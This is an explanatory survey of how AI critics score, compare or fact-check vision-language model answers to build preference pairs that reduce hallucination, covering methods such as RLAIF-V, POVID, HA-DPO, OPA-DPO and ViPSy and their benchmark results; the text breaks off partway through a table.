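# Using AI critics to generate preference data for training vision-language models

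## What AI feedback is and what images add to the problem

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and writes text as output. It can caption a photograph, read a sign or answer a question about a chart. It also tends to make statements that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. One remedy is to collect several of the model's answers to the same image, judge which are better, and train the model towards those. Judging by hand is slow and expensive, so since late 2023 several research groups have used a second AI model, the critic (also called the labeler, judge or annotator), to do it. This approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and it began with text-only language models. Images make it harder, mainly because the critic has to interpret the image correctly before it can reliably judge an answer.

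### How a vision-language model works

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a model with three parts. An image encoder, the existing vision model CLIP, turns the image into a grid of vectors, *Z*. A connector, a single matrix *W*, converts these into vectors *H* = *WZ* of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, receives *H* with the user's question and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents this design as a minimal template. Much of the evidence on AI feedback comes from LLaVA-1.5, a later version that replaces the matrix with a two-layer network and uses a CLIP encoder that takes images 336 pixels square (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024).

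Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned images, so that the image vectors lined up with the language model's vocabulary. They then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. A text-only version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, wrote the answers in those examples. The researchers gave it captions and the coordinates of labelled objects instead of the images, and asked it to answer as if it were looking at the picture.

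### Why the text can read well and be false

Nothing in this arrangement checks the finished text against the image. The probability of each token depends on the image vectors, the question and the words already written, and the language model has learned from large amounts of text which words usually follow which. When the visual signal is weak, the model can rely on these learned patterns instead.

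*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) showed the effect in an earlier generation of captioning models. One model produced the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. To find the source of the error, the researchers compared two simpler models. One predicted objects from the image alone, and its output was a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone, and its top prediction was "fork". Across the models tested, those that hallucinated more also tended to make errors of this linguistic kind.

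Training data adds to the problem. Yu, Yao and colleagues point out in *RLHF-V* that text crawled from the web often doesn't match its image, so training on it in effect teaches the model to hallucinate. Random cropping, a common way of varying training images, can have the same effect because it may cut out an object that the caption still mentions. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* that hallucination can also arise because whoever writes the training answers doesn't know what the model can make out in the image. If an answer includes a detail that the encoder has lost, the model can only reproduce it by guessing, and imitation training rewards the guess. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) list another possible cause in *AMBER*, which is that the model attends less to the image as the answer goes on.

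Hallucination covers more than invented objects. When annotators corrected false passages for the RLHF-V dataset, 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers, and most of the rest concerned attributes and actions. In the same project's human evaluation, 45.9% of answers from GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that accepts images) contained a hallucination, as did 61.0% of answers from LLaVA-1.5. Both models date from 2023, so these rates should not be used as estimates for current models.

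### Preference training and its AI version in text

Imitation training shows a model what to write, but not which of its own habits to drop. Preference training teaches this with preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt (and, for a VLM, the same image), one marked chosen and the other rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark the pairs. A reward model learns from many pairs to score the quality of any answer, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy, the model being improved, to produce answers with high scores. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy of its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model.

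In RLAIF, an AI model rather than a person judges which reply is better. The term comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that describes a two-phase method. In the first phase, the researchers gave harmful requests to a helpful assistant and had it criticise its own reply according to a written principle, then revise it. They repeated this with other principles and trained a model on the final revisions. In the second phase, they sampled two replies from that model to each harmful prompt and asked an AI model, as a multiple-choice question, which reply better satisfied a principle. They used its answers to form preference pairs. For harmlessness, humans contributed only roughly ten principles and a few worked examples. The researchers still used human labels for helpfulness, and trained their reward model on both kinds of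 label. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmfulness.

That experiment did not isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a study from Google, compared the two directly. Lee and colleagues trained small language models on either human preferences (RLHF) or a larger model's preferences (RLAIF), then asked people to rank the outputs. On summarisation, people preferred the RLAIF model to a baseline trained only by imitation 71% of the time, and the RLHF model 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and people had no significant preference when they compared RLAIF and RLHF outputs directly. On harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF model's replies harmless, against 76% for RLHF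 and 64% for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

In the same paper, a critic no larger than the policy still improved summarisation, with people preferring the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. Mixing human and AI labels brought no gain over human labels alone, at least in the way Lee and colleagues tried it.

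*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that RLHF estimates the probability that a person prefers one answer to another, while RLAIF uses an AI model's probability instead. How well this works depends on how closely the AI's probabilities match people's and how the AI's biases affect the trained model. The review adds that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

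### What changes when there is a picture

A photograph shows a grey cat asleep on a windowsill, with a potted plant beside it and rain on the glass. The prompt is "Describe this picture". Answer A reads, "A grey cat sleeps on the windowsill beside a potted plant and a steaming cup of tea, sheltered from the rain running down the glass." Answer B reads, "A grey cat is lying on a windowsill. Next to it is a potted plant." Answer A is better written and mentions the rain, which B leaves out, but there is no cup of tea in the photograph.

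A critic working from the text alone has no reason to mark A down. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, the critic could compare the summaries directly with the original post, which was also text. A visual critic has only what its own image encoder extracts. It is typically a VLM with the same kind of parts as the policy, so it may share the association that put a cup of tea next to a sleeping cat on a rainy day. In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) traced some of the disagreements between GPT-4V and human annotators to GPT-4V misjudging what was in the image. A reward model trained on human labels also needs to perceive images accurately. Sun and colleagues found that theirs sometimes failed to detect hallucinations because it had started as a copy of the imperfect VLM.

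The example also shows why researchers treat visual faithfulness as a separate criterion from helpfulness. An answer is helpful if it is relevant and useful to the person who asked, and visually faithful if it agrees with the image. In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4V score both, along with ethical considerations. On their faithfulness scale, 1 means significantly inaccurate, 3 means moderately faithful but with possible subtle inaccuracies, and 5 means accurate throughout. The helpfulness and faithfulness scores had very similar distributions. They suspected that an answer's apparent helpfulness had influenced its faithfulness score, so including both criteria in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will judge them independently.

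The way the criteria are combined can reverse the label. The Silkie project averaged the scores for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics. Suppose a critic gives answer A 5, 3 and 5 on these criteria, and gives the terse answer B 2, 5 and 5. A averages 4.33 and B 4.0, so the pair trains the policy towards A, which mentions tea that isn't in the image. Sun and colleagues told human annotators to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only if the two were tied, which would have produced the opposite label.

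Putting truth first can favor answers that are faithful but uninformative, such as "There is a cat." Some tests therefore also measure object recall, the share of objects in the image that the answer mentions.

### From human labels to trained critics

The first attempts to train VLMs on preferences relied on human annotators. In September 2023, Sun and colleagues presented LLaVA-RLHF, by their account the first VLM trained with RLHF. It used 10,000 human comparisons, which cost about $3,000 to collect. For RLHF-V, which followed later that year, annotators rewrote the false passages in about 1,400 answers rather than ranking pairs of answers. Each corrected answer became the chosen one and the original became the rejected one.

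Silkie introduced AI critics to VLM training in December 2023. Li and colleagues collected answers to about 80,000 prompts from a pool of 12 VLMs, had GPT-4V score the answers, and trained the open model Qwen-VL-Chat on the resulting data. The dataset is called VLFeedback, and the 2024 paper of that name describes a larger version that includes prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers.

The obvious objection was the dependence on GPT-4V, a commercial model. A method that copies a stronger teacher also doesn't show what to do when no stronger teacher exists. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2024) replaced GPT-4V with open models, in one case using the policy as its own critic. To make judging easy enough for these models, the method splits each answer into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements such as "there is a cup", and asks the critic a yes-or-no question about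 each.

The critics described so far were general-purpose models working from instructions. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, October 2024) trained an open VLM specifically to judge. Its 113,000 training examples include scores for single answers and comparisons between two. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote the reasons for these judgments. Much of the critic's training signal therefore still came from a proprietary model, but users of the finished critic don't have to pay for one.

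### The procedure from start to finish

The projects differ in detail, but the AI-feedback versions share most of this sequence:

1. Gather images and write or collect prompts about them.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt, from the policy itself or from a pool of models.
3. Have the critic score each answer, compare answers two at a time, or check their atomic claims.
4. Turn the verdicts into preference pairs and drop the ties.
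5. Compare a sample of the critic's verdicts with human judgements.
6. Train the policy on the pairs, through a reward model or with DPO.
7. Sample fresh answers from the updated policy (on-policy data) and go through steps 3 to 6 again. Some projects skip this and train once.
8. Test the result for hallucination, and also for object recall and general ability, since a model can cut its errors by saying less.

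### The measures

Seven tests recur in this literature. The first five concern hallucination and the last two general ability.

- **CHAIR**, from Rohrbach and colleagues, compares the objects a caption mentions with those known to be in the image. CHAIR-i is the number of hallucinated objects divided by all objects mentioned; CHAIR-s is the share of sentences that contain at least one. Lower is better. Answer A above mentions a cat, a potted plant and a cup, so its CHAIR-i is 1/3. Recent work such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses the metric but computes CHAIR-s over whole captions, which makes it harsher on long answers.
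- **Object HalBench** applies the same comparison to detailed descriptions of images from COCO, a photo collection with labelled objects. It gives the percentage of answers with a hallucination (response level) and the percentage of object mentions that are false (mention level).
- **AMBER**, from Wang and colleagues, has 1,004 images with labels for objects, attributes and relations. Its description task yields CHAIR, object recall (under the name Cover), the share of answers with any hallucination (Hal), and the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed as likely inventions (Cog). A second task consists of yes-or-no questions, and some papers use only that one.
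- **MMHal-Bench**, from Sun and colleagues, puts 96 open questions, written to make an early LLaVA hallucinate, and has a text-only GPT-4 grade the replies against a human answer and a list of objects. Its makers warn that short or evasive replies can score well.
- **MHumanEval**, from the RLHF-V project, takes 146 items from Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench and has people mark the hallucinations.
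- **MME** tests perception and cognition separately; the cognition part includes code and mathematics.
- **MM-Vet** tests tasks that combine several abilities, among them recognition, reading text in images, spatial awareness and mathematics.

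## Producing the answers that the critic will compare

A preference pair doesn't record why one answer won. Training makes the whole chosen answer more likely relative to the whole rejected one, so the policy learns any difference that recurs across the pairs, whether or not it concerns the image. If the chosen answers tend to be both more accurate and shorter, the policy learns both traits. The recurring differences depend largely on where the answers come from. Researchers have collected answers from a pool of different models, run the policy repeatedly, deliberately degraded good answers, and corrected bad ones.

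### Choosing images and prompts

For VLFeedback, Li and colleagues collected 82,400 prompts about 67,000 images from five kinds of source: general conversation and description, academic tasks such as captioning and classification, questions written to be hard or misleading, specialist material such as documents and medical images, and red-teaming prompts, which try to provoke biased or harmful answers. They took the red-teaming prompts only from the training part of their source, to keep test questions out of the training data. RLAIF-V used far fewer prompts, 4,000 in each of four rounds, but also mixed its sources, which included everyday photographs, landmarks, images from films, questions that need outside knowledge and questions about text in the picture. Yu and colleagues consider this variety important for the preferences to carry over to new tasks.

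Prompts that call for long answers give a model more chances to make mistakes. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses prompts that ask for detailed descriptions or complex reasoning. The images for the descriptions came from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs, each labeled with an average of 21 objects, 18 attributes and 18 relationships. A text-only model can use such labels to check an answer without the image.

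Even dense labels have gaps. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined GPT-4's verdicts on about 250 sentences. With the Visual Genome labels alone, 88.8% of the sentences that GPT-4 flagged as hallucinated really were. After the researchers added missing facts by hand, the share rose to 97.8%. A dataset built from labels alone therefore probably counts some true statements as errors because they describe things nobody labelled.

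### Sampling from a pool of models

For each VLFeedback prompt, Li and colleagues picked at least four of their 12 models at random and collected an answer from each. One of the 12 was GPT-4V, which was also the critic. It gave its own answers an average of 4.70 on the five-point scale across the three criteria. The next highest average was 3.95, for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the lowest was 2.35.

Gaps that wide make it easy to pick a winner. They also mean that the critic probably preferred GPT-4V's answer in most of the comparisons that included one, and from each of those pairs the policy learns GPT-4V's phrasing, layout and usual length along with its accuracy.

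Li and colleagues tested how far these side effects could explain their results. They trained Qwen-VL-Chat on pairs chosen without the critic's scores, always preferring the longest answer in one set and GPT-4V's answer in the other. On the perception part of MME, the original model scored 1439. Training on the longest-answer pairs lowered this to 1334 and training on the GPT-4V pairs lowered it to 1210, while training on pairs based on the critic's scores raised it to 1540. The critic's scores therefore contained useful information beyond an answer's length and which model wrote it.

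Ordinary imitation training on the GPT-4V answers raised the score to 1583, so the answers were not the problem. More likely, when one model's answers are always preferred, the policy can tell chosen from rejected answers by their style, without using the image.

### Sampling the policy several times

In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues avoid differences in voice between answers by having the policy answer the same prompt about the same image several times, with the same decoding settings and a different random seed each time. They call this the deconfounded strategy. Because both answers in a pair come from the same distribution, they share vocabulary and structure and differ mostly in content. For example, one description of a cat on a windowsill might mention a cup of tea and another might not.

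Length can still bias the comparison, because the RLAIF-V critic counts wrong claims and a shorter answer has fewer chances to make them. The researchers therefore dropped pairs with very short chosen answers until the average difference in length was under one word. They also kept at most two pairs per prompt, which saved training time with little loss in performance.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues shows how much the source of the answers matters. They trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the prompts of the RLHF-V dataset. For the first, both answers in each pair came from the policy. For the second, RLHF-V's human-corrected answers replaced the chosen ones. The response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% to 10.1% in the first version and to 25.7% in the second. Accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions rose from 73.5% to 80.1% in the first version but was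 almost unchanged, at 73.3%, in the second.

This happened even though the researchers describe the human-corrected answers as higher in quality. They hypothesize that the replacement introduced shallow patterns, which are surface features that distinguish the chosen text from the rejected text but have nothing to do with truth. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from other possible causes. The annotators had corrected answers from models other than LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the chosen answers differed from the policy's in style and probably also in how likely the policy was to write them.

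Pairs sampled from the policy can't penalize an error that appears in every answer. If every description of the cat wrongly includes a cup of tea, no pair will favor leaving it out. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* and argue that it is why RLAIF-V needs a lot of data and several rounds. The rounds are also slow. Collecting the data for the 7B model took 48 hours on a machine with eight A100 processors, and training took six.

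### Damaging a good answer or the image

One way to produce rejected answers is to add mistakes to good ones. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) used this method, called POVID, in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They took 17,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction data and used the original answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4V then made the rejected answers by inserting plausible mistakes. It added objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, changed the relationships between objects, or altered attributes such as colour. For example, it added fishing poles to a caption about two men in a boat.

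They also added random noise to the image during training, enough to disturb the policy but not a human viewer, and recorded the policy's most likely word at each position. The policy always continued from the words of the chosen answer instead of its own, which kept the recorded text close to that answer. For a picture of a knife and a plate, moderate noise made "fork" a more likely continuation than "plate", the same kind of error that Rohrbach and colleagues had found in captioning models. With too much noise, the most likely word became "pixel", so the amount needs tuning.

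In the researchers' own tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the inserted mistakes lowered CHAIR-s from 66.8 to 39.6, the noisy images to 50.4, and the two together to 31.8.

Yang and colleagues object to inserted mistakes because they are not the policy's own. Making a mistake less likely does little good if the policy would rarely have made it. The noisy images partly meet this objection, since the policy makes those errors itself. Pairs with inserted mistakes can also reward brevity, as in the boat example, where the damaged caption is longer than the original. The "good" answers may contain mistakes too, because GPT-4 wrote them without access to the images, and any mistake it made ends up in the chosen answer.

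### Repairing a bad answer

Xiao and colleagues started from the errors that a model really makes. Their method, HSA-DPO (hallucination severity-aware DPO), has three steps:

1. GPT-4 or GPT-4V goes through a small set of the model's answers sentence by sentence. For each faulty sentence it notes the type of error (object, attribute or relationship), the reason, and a severity from 1 for a minor detail to 3 for an error that changes how a reader understands the scene.
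2. The researchers train an open model on these notes, so that it can detect errors without help from the commercial models.
3. The detector marks the faults in new answers, and an open LLaVA model rewrites each answer accordingly. The rewritten version becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one.

Xiao and colleagues also use the severity scores in training. They average the scores over all the sentences in an answer, counting error-free sentences as zero. A five-sentence answer with one major and one minor error scores (3 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. The higher the average, the more strongly DPO penalizes the rejected answer, so an invented object counts more than a wrong shade of colour. They report that the full method cut the hallucination rate by 36.1% on AMBER and 76.3% on Object HalBench, relative to the base model.

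A repaired answer keeps most of the original, so the two answers should differ mainly in the fault. But the repaired answer also takes on the style of the model that rewrote it, which can seriously damage the model being trained. Zhao and colleagues, who developed HA-DPO (hallucination-aware DPO), first paired their models' descriptions with GPT-4's corrections of them. As training went on, the model became less fluent and eventually repeated the same word or sentence. They concluded that the pairs differed more in style than in truth, so they had GPT-4 rewrite both versions, keeping the errors in one and leaving them out of the other.

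Fluency then held up, but the share of hallucinated sentences in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions fell only modestly, from 36.7% to 34.0%. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) points out that the remedy also makes both answers differ in style from what the policy itself writes. Supplementing about 4,400 HA-DPO pairs with 6,000 closer to the model's own output reduced hallucination significantly, but this also more than doubled the amount of data, so the improvement can't be attributed to style alone.

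Later tests give conflicting results on how well the early methods work. The table shows the response-level hallucination rates on Object HalBench, in per cent, reported by Yu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Nam and Jeong's *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026).

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Yu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Nam and Jeong |
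|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 54.5 | 55.7 | 51.3 |
| POVID (damaged answers) | 48.1 | 50.7 | 31.6 |
| HA-DPO (repaired answers) | 39.9 | 54.0 | 39.0 |
| RLAIF-V (the policy's own samples) | 10.5 | 16.0 | 8.6 |

The reason for the disagreement over POVID and HA-DPO isn't clear. RLAIF-V has by far the lowest rate in all three columns, although it also differs from the other two in its critic and its repeated rounds.

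### Why answers that the policy would almost never write teach it little

Yang and colleagues argue that this pattern occurs because DPO learns poorly from chosen answers that are not on-policy. They call an answer on-policy if the reference model would produce it with more than some small probability.

Part of the argument concerns the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all possible answers *y* of *P*(*y*) log(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)), where *P* is the policy and *Q* the reference model. If *Q*(*y*) is close to zero and the policy gives *y* a substantial probability, the ratio and the penalty both become very large. A language model gives every text some probability, so in practice the penalty is large but finite, and Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the policy can never learn such an answer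 strictly holds only in the limit.

DPO gives each pair a weight that shrinks as the policy comes to favour the chosen answer more than the reference model does. Suppose the chosen answer starts with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and a few updates raise it to 10⁻³⁰. If the rejected answer's probability stays the same, the weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.09 with a common setting of DPO (β = 0.1). The pair then has little further effect on training, even though the policy will still never write the chosen answer.

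Their remedy, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), makes the policy more likely to produce the good answers before DPO begins. The policy answers each prompt, and GPT-4V corrects the faulty sentences with as few changes as possible. The researchers then train a small number of added parameters so that the policy imitates the corrected answers and a set of reference answers. The resulting model is both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. The DPO stage also includes pairs that contrast the original image with a partly masked copy.

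With 4,800 examples and LLaVA-1.5-7B, Yang and colleagues obtained these results on AMBER:

| Training | Answers with a hallucination (%) | Object recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| Imitation step only | 23.2 | 52.8 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 |
| Imitation step, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 |

Each stage alone removes about a third of the hallucinated answers, and the two together remove two thirds. The 13B model showed a similar gap, with 27.5% for DPO only and 12.8% for both stages. Object recall drops only when DPO is used, and the researchers acknowledge that their models have become somewhat cautious and leave out uncertain details. For 200 heavily corrected answers, they found that ordinary DPO hardly changed the probability the model gave them, while the two-stage method clearly raised it. That supports their account, although the imitation step also gives the model extra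 training on good answers, which might help for other reasons.

RLAIF-V reports an exception to the rule. Yu and colleagues trained four models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, on pairs of answers that a different model, the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM, had written and judged. Hallucination fell in all four, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself. A model can evidently learn from another model's answers, at least when that other model wrote both answers in the pair.

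### Guiding the policy's samples with visual evidence

In ViPSy (Nam and Jeong, June 2026), the policy still writes both answers, but it gets a visual cue to help. To build the cue, the policy first captions the image several times. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, produces a new picture from each caption, and a large VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lists the objects that each new picture shares with the original. The objects that keep recurring in these lists form the cue. If one caption of the cat photograph adds a cup of tea, the generated picture will probably contain a cup, but the cup is left out of the cue because the original has none. The cat and the plant are included because they recur.

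The policy then writes eight answers with the cue in its prompt, and the large VLM picks the two that the original image supports best and worst. DPO trains the policy on these two answers with only the original image and prompt, so the model doesn't need a cue after training.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 51.3% to 4.0% on Object HalBench and from 36.8% to 9.6% on AMBER. Accuracy rose by 2.0 to 7.3 points on three general visual tests. The main comparison doesn't include object recall, so it doesn't show whether the model also mentions fewer of the objects that are there.

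Nam and Jeong also had other models write the candidate answers from the same cue. Before training, the policy's mean across five error rates from Object HalBench and AMBER was 25.24. Training on its own answers lowered this to 3.72, while answers from Qwen2.5-VL-72B lowered it only to 11.22, GPT-5 mini to 15.64 and Qwen3-VL-30B to 16.00. The outside models' answers helped much less even though both answers in each pair came from the same model and so matched in style. This is good evidence that the answers need to resemble the policy's own as well as each other. Part of the gap may instead arise because stronger models make fewer of the mistakes that LLaVA-1.5 needs to unlearn.

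The cue accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Without it, the policy's own samples and the large judge reduced the mean error to 7.14, about 84% of the full improvement. Comparing the original image with cropped copies, which needs no image generator, gave a mean error of 4.76. The mean error fell by 85% on LLaVA-1.5-7B but by only 12% to 25% on four newer models, for example from 9.48 to 8.16 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Results from LLaVA-1.5 are therefore a poor guide to how much a current model will gain.

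### Which source to use

The last column of the table is a judgement based on the results above. No study has compared all these options under the same conditions.

| Source of answers | Main cost | Main risk | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of different models | Running many models, with fees for any commercial ones | The policy copies the strongest model's voice and length | The policy rarely gives a good answer to the prompts |
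| Repeated samples from the policy | Computing time for sampling and judging in every round | No pair opposes an error that appears in every sample | The default, if some samples are clearly better than others |
| Damaged answers or images | A set of trusted answers and a model to insert errors | The errors are not ones the policy makes | Good answers already exist and one type of error needs attention |
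| Repaired answers | A model to find the faults and one to rewrite them | The policy learns the rewriter's style, or learns little | The policy repeats the same error in every sample |
| Repaired answers with an imitation step first | The same, plus another training stage | Lower object recall | Examples are few and a strong corrector is available |
| Policy samples guided by a visual cue | Captions, generated images and a large judge for every image | A small return on newer models | Plain sampling has stopped helping and computing time is available |

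## Getting verdicts from the critic and turning them into pairs

A critic can score an answer out of five, pick the better of two answers, or reply yes or no to a question about a single statement. Preference training needs pairs, each with one chosen answer and one rejected answer. Researchers therefore have to decide what to ask the critic and how to convert its replies into pairs, and both decisions affect which answer is chosen.

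### Scoring each answer on several criteria

For each VLFeedback prompt, Li and colleagues sent GPT-4V the image, the prompt, four answers and written guidelines in one request to save on fees. GPT-4V scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations, and gave a short reason for each score. The guidelines describe every point on each scale. On helpfulness, 1 means the answer doesn't address the prompt, 3 means it is moderately helpful with minor issues, and 5 means it adds to the user's understanding of the image. The ethics scale covers safety, privacy, fairness and harmful content.

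The researchers averaged the three scores and ranked the answers by their averages. *K* answers form *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers form six. In each pair, the researchers marked the answer with the higher average as chosen, and they dropped pairs with equal averages. Four answers to each of the 82,400 prompts would give about 494,000 pairs. The dataset has 399,400, so about a fifth of the possible pairs were probably ties.

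Averaging gives the three criteria equal weight, but helpfulness and faithfulness determine the preferred answer in most pairs. Ten of the 12 models in the pool averaged above 4.4 on ethics, so that score seldom separates two answers to an ordinary prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may not be the best way to combine the scores.

Converting scores into pairs also discards the size of the difference between them. An answer with scores of 5, 5 and 5 beats one with 5, 4 and 5 by an average of a third of a point, and beats one with 1, 1 and 5 by an average of 2.67 points. Each comparison yields one pair, and standard DPO treats the two pairs alike.

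GPT-4V explained its scores, so we can see how some of them went wrong. One prompt asked whether there was an analogue clock with a white frame on the wall. All the human annotators agreed that there was, but GPT-4V did not detect it. It gave both answers 5 for helpfulness, but for faithfulness it gave 1 to the correct answer and 5 to the answer that said there was no clock. The false answer therefore became the chosen one.

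Another prompt asked for the main objects in a photograph of a barn. One answer was a single sentence naming a cow and a calf. GPT-4V detected no calf, so it gave this answer 1 for both faithfulness and helpfulness. It thus penalised a supposed error twice here, but only once in the clock example. The winner was a long, rambling description that scored 4 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics. All the annotators thought it was badly written and contained hallucinations, such as tags on the cows' ears. Li and colleagues warn that GPT-4V may favour wordy but inaccurate answers.

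One practical advantage of separate scores is that other researchers can combine them in their own way. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), a study of training VLMs on data held in several separate places, turned the VLFeedback scores into new pairs and sorted them into image description, medical images and text-rich images. Reusing the scores also passes on GPT-4V's mistakes, so a model trained in 2026 can still learn from a score that is wrong because GPT-4V overlooked a clock.

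### Comparing answers two at a time

A critic that scores answers out of five has to apply the same standard to every answer, while one that compares two answers only has to decide which is better. The preference in a comparison can change with the order of the answers, so Xiong and colleagues had LLaVA-Critic judge every pair in both orders.

The policy first writes five answers to the same prompt about the same image. LLaVA-Critic compares each answer with the other four, once in each position, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 comparisons. When answer *i* comes first and answer *j* second, the result is a number *a*ᵢⱼ, the score of *j* relative to *i*. The total for answer *i* is

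*r*ᵢ = Σₖ *a*ₖᵢ − Σₗ *a*ᵢₗ

where *k* and *l* each run over the other four answers. The first sum measures how well answer *i* did when it came second. The second sum measures how well its rivals did when answer *i* came first, which is why the formula subtracts it.

A simple case with two answers shows how this removes the effect of order. Suppose answer A deserves one point more than answer B, but the critic adds two points to whichever answer it reads second. With A first, B's relative score is −1 + 2 = 1. With B first, A's relative score is 1 + 2 = 3. Either comparison alone would favour the answer read second. The formula gives A a total of 3 − 1 = 2 and B a total of 1 − 3 = −2, so A wins.

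The bonus cancels only if it is the same size in both orders. A preference for long answers doesn't cancel at all, because an answer is just as long in either position.

Xiong and colleagues then keep the answers with the highest and lowest totals as the pair. The three in the middle affect the totals but never appear in the training data. Five answers form ten pairs, so this rule is much more selective than VLFeedback's, which keeps every pair that isn't tied. A wide gap between the two answers should make a wrong label less likely, since a small scoring error can easily swap neighbours in the ranking but will rarely swap the top and bottom.

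### Checking an answer claim by claim

Scores and comparisons both ask the critic to judge a whole answer. In a long description it has to find the false statements, decide how serious they are, and weigh them against everything the answer gets right. Yu and colleagues argue that this is too hard for open models, and RLAIF-V breaks the task into smaller ones:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims. It works from the text alone and leaves out opinions and subjective statements.
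2. The language model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
3. The critic receives the image and one question. The researchers record the probability that its reply would be "yes", *p*(yes), and the probability that it would be "no", *p*(no).
4. If *p*(no) is greater than *p*(yes), the claim counts as rejected.
5. The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims. If two answers to the same prompt have different scores, the one with the higher score is the chosen answer. Equal scores produce no pair.

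Splitting answers and writing questions don't require a large model. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, on 2,000 examples of each task written by the larger Llama 3 70B. Collecting the examples took 1.2 hours on a machine with eight A100 processors, and the training took half an hour.

For example, the earlier description of a sleeping cat with an invented cup of tea might split into seven claims: the cat is grey, it is asleep, it is on the windowsill, there is a potted plant beside it, there is a cup of tea, the tea is steaming, and rain is running down the glass. A reliable critic would reject the claims about the cup and the steam, giving the description a score of −2. The plainer description, with a cat, a windowsill and a plant, scores 0 and becomes the chosen answer.

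That single invented cup lowered the score by two points because the splitting step turned it into two claims. If the language model had written "there is a steaming cup of tea" as one claim, the score would have been −1. The score therefore depends partly on a model that isn't given the image.

The score also ignores some information that the critic provides. A claim with probabilities of 0.51 for "no" and 0.49 for "yes" counts as much as one with 0.99 and 0.01. A wrong shade of blue counts as much as an invented person. Xiao and colleagues addressed this problem in HSA-DPO by grading the severity of errors. Opinions don't count, so calling a scene cosy or menacing doesn't affect an answer's score.

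Negative statements are another likely source of errors. The instructions for writing questions require the model to keep words such as "not" and "no", so "There is no dog in the picture" would become something like "Is there no dog in the picture?" In English, a person who sees no dog could answer either "yes" or "no", and the critic's probabilities may be equally hard to interpret.

A critic may also say "yes" too readily. *VaPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada et al., 2025) describes this as a common fault of VLMs such as LLaVA when they answer yes-or-no questions. If the critic accepts the false claims in both answers, the scores tie and the pair can't be used. If it accepts them in only one, the label may be wrong.

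A later method uses the same count without an outside critic. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), the policy writes three answers to each prompt and then answers short questions about the claims in them. An answer ranks lower the more often the policy replies "no" to questions about its claims. The method relies on the policy being more accurate in short answers than in long ones. If the policy makes the same mistake in both, the check can't detect it.

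### Counting errors or measuring their share

Scoring by the number of rejected claims takes no account of how much an answer says. An alternative is to divide the rejected claims by the total number of claims, and the two rules can disagree. Suppose that a policy describes a street scene twice and that the critic checks both descriptions:

| | Claims | Rejected | Not rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
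| Answer A | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Answer B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25% |

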